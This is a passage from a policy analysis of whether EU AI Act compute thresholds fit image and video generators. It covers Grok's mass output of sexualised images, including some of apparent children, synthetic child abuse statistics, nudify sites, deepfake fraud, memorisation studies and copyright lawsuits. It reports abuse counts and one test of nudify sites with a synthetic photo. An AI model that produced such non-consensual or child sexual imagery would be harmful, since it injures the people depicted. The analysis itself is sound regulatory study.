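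A developer could test the saturation argument fairly directly by training the same generator with several amounts of compute, then showing the clips to ordinary viewers in a realistic feed and to professional analysts with their usual tools. If the versions trained with more compute deceived no more people in either group, the risk of manipulation would be a poor reason to regulate video generators by training compute. If they deceived many more analysts, that would justify the threshold better than the current evidence on voters does.

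## Intimate-image abuse, child abuse material and impersonation fraud

People already make sexual images of real people without their consent on a very large scale. Doing so takes only a tool that does not refuse, whereas a synthetic video could start a war only through an unlikely run of events. Intimate-image abuse, synthetic child abuse material and impersonation fraud are the best-documented harms of image and video generators, so they are a good test of whether the damage depends much on training compute.

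### What happened with Grok

On 29 December 2025, X users got a tool for editing pictures with Grok, xAI's chatbot. They could ask Grok in a short message to alter a photo of a real person, and the result would appear publicly on X. Many users asked it to undress people or put them in sexual poses, and some of the people in the photos were children. Victims ranged from OnlyFans performers to a deputy prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

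The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that time. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which CCDH scaled up to the full 4.6 million:

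101 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

With a random sample of this size, the sampling error on the 3 million figure is about 1%. The figure for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 cases, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives 23,000 as a minimum, but it is a central estimate.

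The estimate depends more on the definition of "sexualised" than on sampling error. CCDH's definition included people in swimwear, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so some of the pictures were probably mild. A count of finished pictures also cannot show how many were of real people, or how many of those people had agreed.

Two other counts help to check the estimate. The New York Times ran two AI models on 525,000 of Grok's images and reviewed a selection by hand, according to an article in a hearing record of the US House of Representatives (2026). Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed one day of Grok's posts for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

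| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | 1 day | About 160,000 | 6,700 |
| New York Times | Sexualised images of women | 9 days | 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of women, men and children | 11 days | 3.0 million | 11,400 |

The three counts used different definitions and covered different days, but their hourly rates differ by less than a factor of two. Grok was clearly producing well over 100,000 such images a day.

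X limited the tool to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on using it to undress people in images on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still do this afterwards. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

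xAI seems to have put few people on preventing this. Vergnolle cites reporting, based on internal documents, that two or three people worked on Grok's safety team for most of 2025. In the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

### The Commission's case against X

The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 26 January 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require X to assess and reduce systemic risks from its service (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

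"Systemic risk" has a different meaning in the DSA. It covers the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's well-being, regardless of how capable a model is. The Commission can therefore decide this case without knowing Grok's training compute. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X sent a special risk assessment before introducing features that would critically change its risks.

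Vergnolle's research suggests that X has a weak defence on the first point. X has published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, it classified the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. X might have sent the Commission a separate assessment of Grok, but the decision to investigate suggests that the Commission has doubts.

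As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a decision. This is slow for the victims but not unusual under the DSA. The Commission opened proceedings over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings only on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In a final decision, the Commission can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the percentage that the AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose models.

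X has already received a €120 million DSA fine for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026 (Le Courrier du Vietnam, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X is still asking an EU court to annul the decision to fine it, and the US Justice Department has applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). A fine over Grok would probably meet the same resistance.

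### Synthetic child abuse material

The best regular figures on synthetic child abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to remove it. In 2025 it identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

That modest rise came with a large shift from still images to video. The IWF found 3,440 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*. If the IWF counted both years the same way, the number of still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,500.

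The number of still images has since increased again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, and that girls appeared in 98% of the 2026 images for which the IWF recorded age and gender.

The AI videos also tend to be more extreme. The IWF put 65% of those from 2025 in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of other videos, according to *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026). Unlike a camera, a generator can show abuse that no one has committed. But many of the AI videos show real, recognisable children, according to *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (Internet Watch Foundation, 2026), so they are not victimless.

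AI-generated material is still a very small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) handles. The IWF received 491 reports containing such material in 2025, according to its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). That is about one in 635 of the 312,030 reports it confirmed that year. These figures cover only what analysts found, and the true amount in circulation could be far higher.

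A British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

CCDH's figure of 23,000 Grok images is about five times the number of AI images the IWF found in all of 2025, but the two organisations used different criteria. The IWF counts only images that meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, while CCDH counted sexualised images of people who appeared to be children. The Commission has said only that some of Grok's output "may amount to" abuse material.

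#### Why small open models matter

The Internet Watch Foundation's totals do not show which models the offenders used, but the timing gives some idea of how much compute was needed. The charity began monitoring AI in early 2023, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The image generators available then were probably trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, since even the later Stable Diffusion 3 used less than that.

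A developer loses control of a model once people can download it. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can block requests, close accounts and report users to the police. It can't do any of this when people run copies on their own computers, and releasing a safer version later doesn't replace the copies they already have.

People can also adapt a downloaded model with very little compute. A week on a single A100 chip provides at most about one fifty-thousandth of the compute at the upper threshold, and someone who makes such a small modification would not normally take on a provider's duties under the AI Act. Criminal law is better suited to these cases. The UK has made it an offence to adapt or distribute models designed to generate child abuse material, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

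The sudden appearance of video is the strongest sign that better models increase this harm. Realistic video takes more compute than still images, and offenders evidently could not make much of it before 2025. But the three video generators on Epoch's list (Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3) were available only through their developers' own services. If offenders mostly used downloadable models, which seems likely because nobody can filter the output, those models were probably below the upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Technical progress made the abuse worse, apparently without any model having to cross that threshold.

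### Nudify services

Commercial "nudify" sites undress people in photos that users upload, and many can also produce explicit videos. The ten most visited had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Nine of them were still accessible in Germany and Italy on 2 December, the day the EU's ban took effect.

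The sites' main safeguard seems to be a box that users tick to confirm they have the person's consent. To avoid using a real person's photo, Mantzarlis tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person. No site rejected the picture over its content, and six showed a nude result for free. This doesn't prove that the sites would accept every photo of a real person, but they have no obvious way to tell whether the person in a photo has consented.

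At least two of the sites send photos to a model they label as Qwen, the name of a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The label doesn't specify the version, so it doesn't help estimate the model's training compute. But it shows that a nudify business can operate without training its own large model.

Mantzarlis found that these sites also rely on Google and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and that Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. The Commission has since asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that the problem of non-consensual AI images on X extends well beyond those made with Grok, X's own tool, and that X blocked research into them by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch.

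### Impersonation fraud

Reliable figures for money lost to synthetic video and voices are hard to find. Fraud statistics usually sort cases by type of scam, such as fake investments or fake invoices, and victims often can't tell how the criminals made a recording. The evidence on how many people see the scams is better.

The European Commission's case against Meta concerns millions of deceptive advertisements shown billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated footage to make it look as if public figures had made money from an investment. The Commission cites a risk of severe financial losses but does not give a total or the share of advertisements that used AI.

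With an audience of that size, a scam can make money even if it convinces very few people. If one in a million views produced a victim, a billion views would produce 1,000 victims. A more realistic fake might raise the success rate, but scammers could also reach more victims by buying more advertisements, and Meta's failure to detect fake accounts made that easier.

Other frauds target one person. In February 2024, Hong Kong police described a case in which an employee of a multinational company, later identified as the British engineering firm Arup, transferred about HK$200 million (roughly $26 million) after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. OpenAI had not yet presented the first Sora when police made the case public, so the fraud did not require any of the three video generators on Epoch's list.

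The compute thresholds are even less relevant to voice fraud. The Commission leaves out models that only generate speech, so a company could sell a very convincing voice-cloning model without taking on any of the duties that begin at 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP.

### What explains the damage

The table sets each harm beside what is known about the models involved.

| Harm | Model involved | Training compute | What best explains the scale |
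|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images on X | The model behind Grok's editor | Not published | Weak safeguards and a very large platform |
| Synthetic child abuse images | Mostly unidentified | 10^23 FLOP or less is probably enough | Open release, which removes safeguards |
| Synthetic child abuse videos | Mostly unidentified | Probably below 10^25 FLOP | Better video models and open release |
| Nudify sites | At least two use an open model | Unknown, because the version is unclear | Open release and no real check on consent |
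| Scam advertisements | Unidentified | Unknown | Reach through paid advertising |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Speech generators | Irrelevant to both thresholds | Victims' trust in a familiar voice |

Grok is the hardest case to classify because xAI has not disclosed whether its image editor shares parameters with one of the company's large language models. The editor's total training compute could therefore be above or below 10^25 FLOP.

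The sequence of events is better evidence of the cause than the missing compute figure would be. The surge began when X users got a new editing feature, and X responded by restricting who could use it and what it would do. Neither step required a change in the model's training compute. GPT-4o, which Epoch AI places above 10^25 FLOP, had been able to generate images since March 2025, and there is no known episode of comparable size involving ChatGPT. High training compute was therefore not enough to cause this kind of abuse, and the nudify sites suggest that it wasn't necessary either.

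All the sexual-image cases involved weak or missing safeguards. Wide reach and open release can each increase the harm. Grok gave existing X users a way to make these images and published the results where the victims' friends and colleagues could see them. An open model has no built-in audience, but many separate operators can use it to offer the same service, and it remains available to others after a regulator closes one site.

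Training compute still matters a little because it helps determine what a generator can make. A model too weak to produce a recognisable face would be of little use for this abuse. But image generators passed that point years ago, at around 10^23 FLOP, and further increases in compute can't explain why one capable model causes far more harm than another.

### Whether these harms are systemic under the AI Act

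Appendix 1.1 of the EU's Code of Practice mentions child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among its examples of risks to consider. xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, so if Grok's image editor is part of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the company must consider these risks. It could still conclude that they are not systemic, because a systemic risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities.

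The requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models is a serious obstacle, because this risk would largely remain without them. If every model above 10^25 FLOP disappeared, nudify sites and people who make child abuse material on their own computers could continue with smaller ones.

The opposing argument is that a leading model with mass distribution increases the scale of abuse so much that it creates a different risk. Hacker and colleagues think a familiar harm can qualify as a systemic risk under current law if the most advanced models raise its level significantly. Before Grok's editor, someone usually had to find a specialised tool and then spread the picture themselves. Grok combined editing and distribution in an app that millions of people already used, and users produced millions of images within days. The model's capability may also have contributed to that reach,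 because people are more likely to use a chatbot that follows casual instructions well and works on almost any photo.

But suppose X had connected Grok to a much smaller image editor, with the same weak safeguards and the same public replies. This is realistic, since Grok relied on a separate company's image model until December 2024. The pictures might have looked somewhat worse, but the popularity of nudify sites suggests that many people would have used the tool anyway. If so, most of the increase came from X's audience rather than the model's advanced capabilities. Reach can help show that a risk has a significant effect on the EU market, but the definition also requires the risk to be specific to those capabilities.

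Nudify sites fit the requirement that a risk can spread through the value chain well, because they are businesses built on other companies' models, but those models may be far from the most advanced. Grok may well have been among the most advanced, but it fits the requirement less well because its images spread mainly among the users of one platform.

Sexual images like those Grok produced don't seem to be a systemic risk as the AI Act defines it, however severe they are. Video is less clear. If only the largest generators could make long, realistic clips of a particular person with a matching voice, and those clips did much more damage than existing fakes, the risk could be specific to advanced capabilities. That argument would weaken once smaller models could make similar clips.

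Even if these harms counted as systemic risks under the AI Act, the Act might add little to the obligations of a company in X's position, because recital 118 lets a very large platform rely on its risk management under the Digital Services Act. In Grok's case, a regulator who accepted X's risk management under that law would have relied on a risk assessment that, as far as outsiders can tell, X never made.

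## Copyright: training data, outputs and the duties that start at 10^23 FLOP

The AI Act's copyright duties begin at the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, so a provider cannot avoid them by showing that its generator poses no systemic risk. Ordinary copyright law also applies to models of any size and raises two separate questions about generators.

One copyright question is whether a developer may copy protected pictures and films to train a model. Copying normally requires the owner's permission. EU law makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but owners can opt out unless the mining is for scientific research. American developers rely on fair use, a defence that depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

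The other copyright question is who is liable when a generator's output is too close to a protected work or character. A generator may never reproduce the unlicensed photos it was trained on, but a user can upload a still from a film and have the character animated even by a generator trained only on licensed material. According to *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026), researchers have focused almost entirely on copying from training data, although film-makers now routinely animate reference pictures.

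### How often generators reproduce their training data

A generator has memorised a training example if it can produce a near-identical copy. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) describes the best-known evidence, a 2023 attack on Stable Diffusion by Carlini and colleagues. Carlini's team took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures and generated 500 images from each, or 175 million in total. When at least 10 of the 500 images were nearly identical to one another, the team compared them with the training data. They confirmed 94 copies by a strict numerical test and 109 by eye.

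That is about one caption in 3,700, even though the attackers chose the captions most likely to work, so an ordinary user would rarely get a copy by accident. But the count of 94 is a minimum, because the attack could find only pictures that the model produced repeatedly when given the right caption.

Sharma and Martiniani recovered memorised pictures without using captions. They added a controlled amount of noise to an image, had Stable Diffusion v1.4 remove it, and repeated this thousands of times, starting each time from the previous result. Eventually the image settled on a scene that the model could restore even after almost complete corruption. One such scene, a room with a yellow chair, lasted for more than 2,000 cycles. A reverse image search led to online shops that paste different artworks into the same picture of a room, so the training data probably contained many near-copies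 of that picture. The method needs control over denoising that users of a hosted service don't normally have.

Newer image models may copy less exactly. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 did not fully reproduce a picture that version 1.4 had memorised, but it still generated recognisable elements of the picture, such as a person in a particular pose.

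Video models also memorise training data. In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) prompted four open generators with 500 captions from the most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a public video dataset. They compared every frame of each generated clip with every frame of the training clips, and counted the clip as a copy if the best match was close enough. Two versions of VideoCrafter copied training footage in just under 4% of clips, ModelScope in 18% and LaVie in 20%. ModelScope also reproduced still images memorised by Stable Diffusion, the image model its developers built it on.

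These rates are not comparable with the much lower result for Stable Diffusion. Chen and colleagues counted generated clips rather than captions, and they treated a clip as a match if a single frame matched. The generators they tested are also much older and smaller than Veo 3 or Sora 2. Outsiders cannot run the same test on those models because they don't have the training data. Even for LaVie, Chen and colleagues lacked part of the training data, because its developers also used 25 million private clips.

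### Whether training compute predicts copying

Duplication is the best-established cause of memorisation. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that attackers extract pictures more successfully when the training data contain more duplicates, and that removing duplicates helps prevent this. If a dataset contains 1,000 copies of a picture, the model trains on that picture 1,000 times as often. Captions also matter. Earlier work cited by Sharma and Martiniani found that copying was common in models that take text prompts and much rarer in models that don't.

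The amount of data and the size of the model have opposite effects. In the experiments for *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), networks began to memorise later when they had more training examples, and earlier when they had more parameters. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern and finds that the delay grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Each of these choices has a different effect on training compute:

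| Change to the training run | Training compute | Copying of individual examples |
|---|---|---|
| More distinct examples, same number of steps | No change | Starts later |
| More steps on the same examples | Rises | More likely |
| Larger model, same data and steps | Rises | Starts earlier |
| New examples in place of duplicates | No change | Less likely |

Training compute alone is a poor guide to how likely a model is to memorise and copy its training data. A developer could use 10^24 FLOP on one pass through a huge collection, or on a hundred passes through a collection one-hundredth the size. The second model would be much more likely to memorise what it was trained on.

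This conclusion relies partly on experiments with very small networks. The largest in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* had 16 million parameters, and Movie Gen has about 2,000 times as many. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* argues that large models rarely memorise in practice because they would have to train for far too long. That is compatible with the results for Stable Diffusion if models rarely memorise a typical picture but can memorise one that is heavily duplicated in the training data.

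Removing duplicates from the training data won't stop a generator from learning to draw a character like Darth Vader, because it can learn from thousands of different pictures without memorising any of them. A more capable model will probably draw him more accurately and in more situations, so compute may matter somewhat more for characters than for memorised images. But a picture doesn't have to be perfect to infringe, and people were already generating recognisable film characters with the image models of 2022.

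### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses stock and news photographs, accused Stability AI of copying millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. Many people expected the case to show how English law treats AI training, but Getty dropped the training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim over outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced Getty's examples. The court therefore did not decide whether the training or the outputs infringed copyright.

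Getty's remaining argument was that Stable Diffusion itself was an "infringing copy" of its photographs, and that Stability had imported it into the UK by offering it for download. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales rejected this. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, such as a file in cloud storage, but held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point. In an earlier case, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second in which it held copied data. In her view, Stable Diffusion's parameters had never held any of Getty's pictures and were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

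The Getty judgment is a weaker guide to future cases because both sides agreed that the model stored no pictures, so the judge had no reason to examine the evidence on memorisation. A claimant who could recover a particular photograph from a model would have a much better argument. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal paper, argues that memorised data are in a model whether or not anyone extracts them. A Munich court took a similar view a week after the Getty judgment, in a case about song lyrics that OpenAI's language models had memorised.

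The judgment quotes an internal Stability email from February 2023, in which an employee wrote that every model then in development was "not releasable" because of problems that included replicated logos and copyrighted artworks.

Even if Getty won, its argument would apply to developers that release their models openly, but not to a company such as Midjourney that runs its generator only on its own servers. The judge found that people in the UK may have downloaded Stable Diffusion millions of times, and that this would have counted as importing it. Using the model through Stability's website would not, because the model stayed on servers abroad.

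Getty won a narrow trade mark claim because some outputs carried its watermark. According to the law firm CMS, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the win covered only versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion. In December 2025, the judge let Getty appeal on the "infringing copy" point but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, according to Popple and Acton (2026) of the law firm Taylor Wessing. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

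### The film studios' cases

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in California in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. Unlike Getty, they are pursuing claims about both training and outputs, and their complaints include pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions.

The case is still in discovery. On 29 September 2026, a judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must hand over a complete copy of the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The copy includes captions and goes to cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. A named person must also swear that nothing is missing. The studios can then check for duplicates of their films and compare training pictures with outputs, which outside researchers cannot do. Law360's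 *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a judge also ordered the studios to produce some data on their own use of AI.

Midjourney has asked the court to dismiss the claim that it contributes to infringement by its users. It relies on a Supreme Court ruling from March 2026 that limited internet providers' liability for what their customers copy. The studios reply that the ruling allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in mid-October. Even if Midjourney wins it, the studios can still argue that the company itself infringes.

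The three studios also sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the Hailuo video generator, in September 2025. The dispute over ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 began in February 2026, when users shared clips of famous characters and actors. Disney demanded in a letter that ByteDance stop, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. Neither dispute appears to have led to a ruling on whether the generator infringes copyright. If the companies trained their models in China, American claims about training could face the same problem Getty had in London. Claims about clips delivered to American users depend much less on where the models were trained.

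#### Other cases that could settle the two questions

American courts have not settled whether training an image generator is fair use. EVOX, a company that licenses photographs of cars, has sued Stability AI, Runway and others over about 104,000 pictures. In October 2026, Stability, Runway and the art site DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late and that the outputs copy only a photographic "look" (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026). A federal appeals court has ruled against a legal-research start-up in a dispute over Westlaw's content, but emphasised that the case did not involve generative AI (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

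European rulings may come sooner. Germany's highest civil court is due to decide on 17 December 2026 whether the non-profit LAION infringed a photographer's copyright by building a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). Stability used LAION datasets to train Stable Diffusion. On outputs, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The Court need not follow this advice, but if it does, picture agencies and film studios could try the same argument against generators.

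### What the AI Act requires

Article 53(1) of the AI Act gives the provider of every general-purpose model two copyright duties. Under point (c), the provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect opt-outs from text and data mining. Under point (d), the provider must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train the model. Open-source providers have both duties too.

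Recital 106 says that the policy duty should apply wherever the training took place. This addresses the problem that ended Getty's training claim, but through a regulator rather than by giving Getty a right to compensation. The AI Office checks whether a provider has a policy and a summary, but under recital 108 it does not assess individual works for infringement.

Providers that sign the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice promise not to bypass paywalls when collecting data, to obey robots.txt (the file that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid), and to take technical measures against infringing outputs. Signatories to this chapter include Black Forest Labs and Google, but not Midjourney or xAI.

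#### What a training summary discloses

In the Commission's template for the summary, providers report the types of data, their amounts within broad ranges, and the main sources, including public datasets, licensed collections, web pages, users' data and synthetic data. For web pages, a large provider must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from each. Smaller providers can list fewer.

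A photographer could therefore learn that a developer had taken pictures from a particular stock-photo site, but not whether hers were among them. That may be enough for her to start asking questions or negotiate a licence, but it is much less information than Midjourney must give the studios. The summary is also of little use for judging the risk of memorisation, because the template does not require developers to state how often each picture appears.

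The Act does not create a central register, so it is unclear how many providers of image and video generators have published a summary. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to publish one, so a missing summary is not necessarily a breach. xAI's description of the data for its image model Aurora as "billions of examples" from the internet would fall well short of the template, but Aurora is old enough for the later deadline. The Commission's copyright questions to more than 30 companies may produce better information, although the answers need not become public.

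#### What the two thresholds change

Crossing 10^25 FLOP adds nothing to either copyright duty. A generator trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP needs the same kind of policy and summary as one trained with a hundred times as much. The extra duties above 10^25 FLOP concern safety and security, and none requires a provider to license more pictures or disclose more about where they came from.

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, suits copyright better than the higher one, but it still misses some relevant cases. Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model with the best-documented memorisation, was probably trained with less compute than that. A hobbyist who adapts an open generator to imitate one living illustrator would not normally have the duties that start at this threshold either. Copyright law can still apply in both cases, but the illustrator has to discover the copying herself and go to court.

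### Whether harm to creative industries could be a systemic risk

Getty told the High Court that unlicensed training was an existential threat to creative industries. If that is even partly right, the harm could meet two parts of the Act's definition of systemic risk. Widespread loss of income among photographers, illustrators and film crews could be a significant effect on the EU market. The harm could also spread through the value chain, because companies build generators into design and editing software. Rights holders could add that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property.

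A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is also the difficulty with classifying intimate-image abuse as one. Copyright infringement fairly clearly fails this test, because small and old models also copy, and how much a model copies depends heavily on how developers prepare its data.

Lost work is a stronger candidate for a harm specific to advanced capabilities. A cheap image generator can replace a stock photo, but replacing a film crew takes long, consistent, high-quality footage that perhaps only the largest video models can produce. The harm could be specific to those models if producers cut their spending on crews only after such models appeared, and smaller models could not do the same work.

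Image and video generators can take work from photographers and film crews without infringing copyright. Since 2023, Getty has sold an image generator trained entirely on licensed pictures, and customers who use it may still hire fewer photographers. A video generator with a fully licensed training set could put just as many people out of work as one trained on pirated films. The systemic-risk duties would not help much either. A provider can test whether its model gives dangerous instructions, but it can stop the model competing with film crews only by making it worse at producing film. Licensing terms, collective bargaining and support for people who lose work, which don't require a compute threshold, seem better suited to the problem.

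## Whether a compute threshold suits images and video, and what could replace it

Most documented harms from image and video generators depend less on training compute than on training data, safeguards and audience size. The 10^25 FLOP presumption could still make sense for these models if extra compute gave them abilities that matter for systemic risk, or if every alternative were worse.

### What extra compute improves

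Scaling laws hold for pictures and video as well as for text. For *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), researchers at OpenAI trained transformers of many sizes on images, video, images paired with text, and mathematics problems. In each domain, the prediction error L fell as training compute C grew, along the same kind of curve:

L(C) = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

L∞ is the error that no amount of compute would remove, because the data are partly random. C₀ and α are constants that differ between kinds of data. Every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the removable part of the error by the same proportion.

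Diffusion transformers follow a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws For Diffusion Transformers* (2024) describes a curve, based on experiments on image models with between 10^17 and 6 × 10^18 FLOP, that accurately predicted the error of a billion-parameter model trained with 10^21 FLOP. The pictures also improved on a standard score that compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) found scaling laws for video with budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP. Stability AI's researchers reported that, among the models behind Stable Diffusion 3, those with lower error tended to get higher ratings from human viewers.

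All these training runs used less than a hundredth of the compute at the upper threshold, so applying the curves to Veo or Sora means extrapolating a long way. The experiments also measured prediction error and picture quality, not danger. A video generator can reduce its error a great deal by getting light, texture and movement right, whereas a language model's error is hard to reduce beyond a certain point without getting facts and arithmetic right.

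Based on the figures worked out earlier, training Movie Gen once on a full-length clip of about 16 seconds takes roughly 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP. The same compute could train a language model of the same size on about 180,000 tokens of text, or roughly 135,000 words, the length of a long novel. The clip may contain things the novel lacks, such as how cloth folds when someone sits down. But a large share of the compute goes into surface detail that makes a picture look real and is of little use for solving problems.

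The OpenAI experiments also contain the best evidence against dismissing compute used to train on pixels. When the researchers retrained their image models to classify photographs, larger models kept doing better even after their error at predicting pictures had almost stopped falling. Training on pixels may therefore keep adding useful knowledge after viewers can no longer see an improvement. But classifying photographs is very different from planning an attack, and the largest gain in video planning described earlier came from a million well-chosen puzzle examples, not from a larger training run.

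Training on images and video therefore probably produces much less general capability per FLOP than training on text. A developer could test this by training video generators at several scales and measuring how well each one can plan, deceive expert viewers and help robots. No one seems to have published such a scaling curve.

### The case for keeping one threshold

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that relied on training compute and cost, and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted, advises against using training compute alone. One reason is that models in different modalities use "vastly different amounts of training compute". The report adds that algorithms are quickly becoming more efficient, and that compute does not reflect how widely people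 use a model.

They still think compute is useful as an easy first filter. They compare possible triggers by how early a developer knows the quantity, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on timing but less well on measurement and checking for video models, because the usual 6PD shortcut can miss half the total compute and the leading developers publish almost nothing.

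Supporters of a single threshold can also point out that a provider can rebut the presumption, and that wrongly including a model leads at worst to some unnecessary safety work. Few companies can afford a training run of this size, so the total burden is small.

A better argument for a single threshold is that the boundary between modalities is disappearing. If the EU exempted pure video generators, a developer could train one model on text and video, then sell it through a service that returns only video. The model would keep what it had learned from the text, and someone who stole it might be able to recover those abilities with a little further training. Such a case would be hard to judge from outside, as Google's Gemini Omni Flash has already shown.

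Lawmakers could make the exemption depend on how the developer built the model rather than on what the product outputs. The Commission would then have to examine the architecture and training data of each model whose provider claimed the exemption. It does roughly the same when a provider contests the presumption, so the exemption would save little work unless it came with a quicker procedure.

The filter's main weakness is that it misses models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, even though intimate-image abuse and the memorisation of training pictures both occur with such models. No later stage of the process corrects for this unless the Commission designates those models one by one. The argument for an easily applied first filter is reasonably strong for rare, catastrophic risks that may need a very capable model, but weak for the harms that generators are known to cause.

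### Four alternatives applied to three models

The table shows which of three example models would face extra duties under each rule. The first is an image model that anyone can download, trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The second is the video generator from the earlier example, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The third is a chatbot with native image generation, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Trigger | Open image model | Video generator | Chatbot that makes images |
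|---|---|---|---|
| Current presumption, 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | Yes |
| General threshold of 10^26 FLOP | No | No | Yes |
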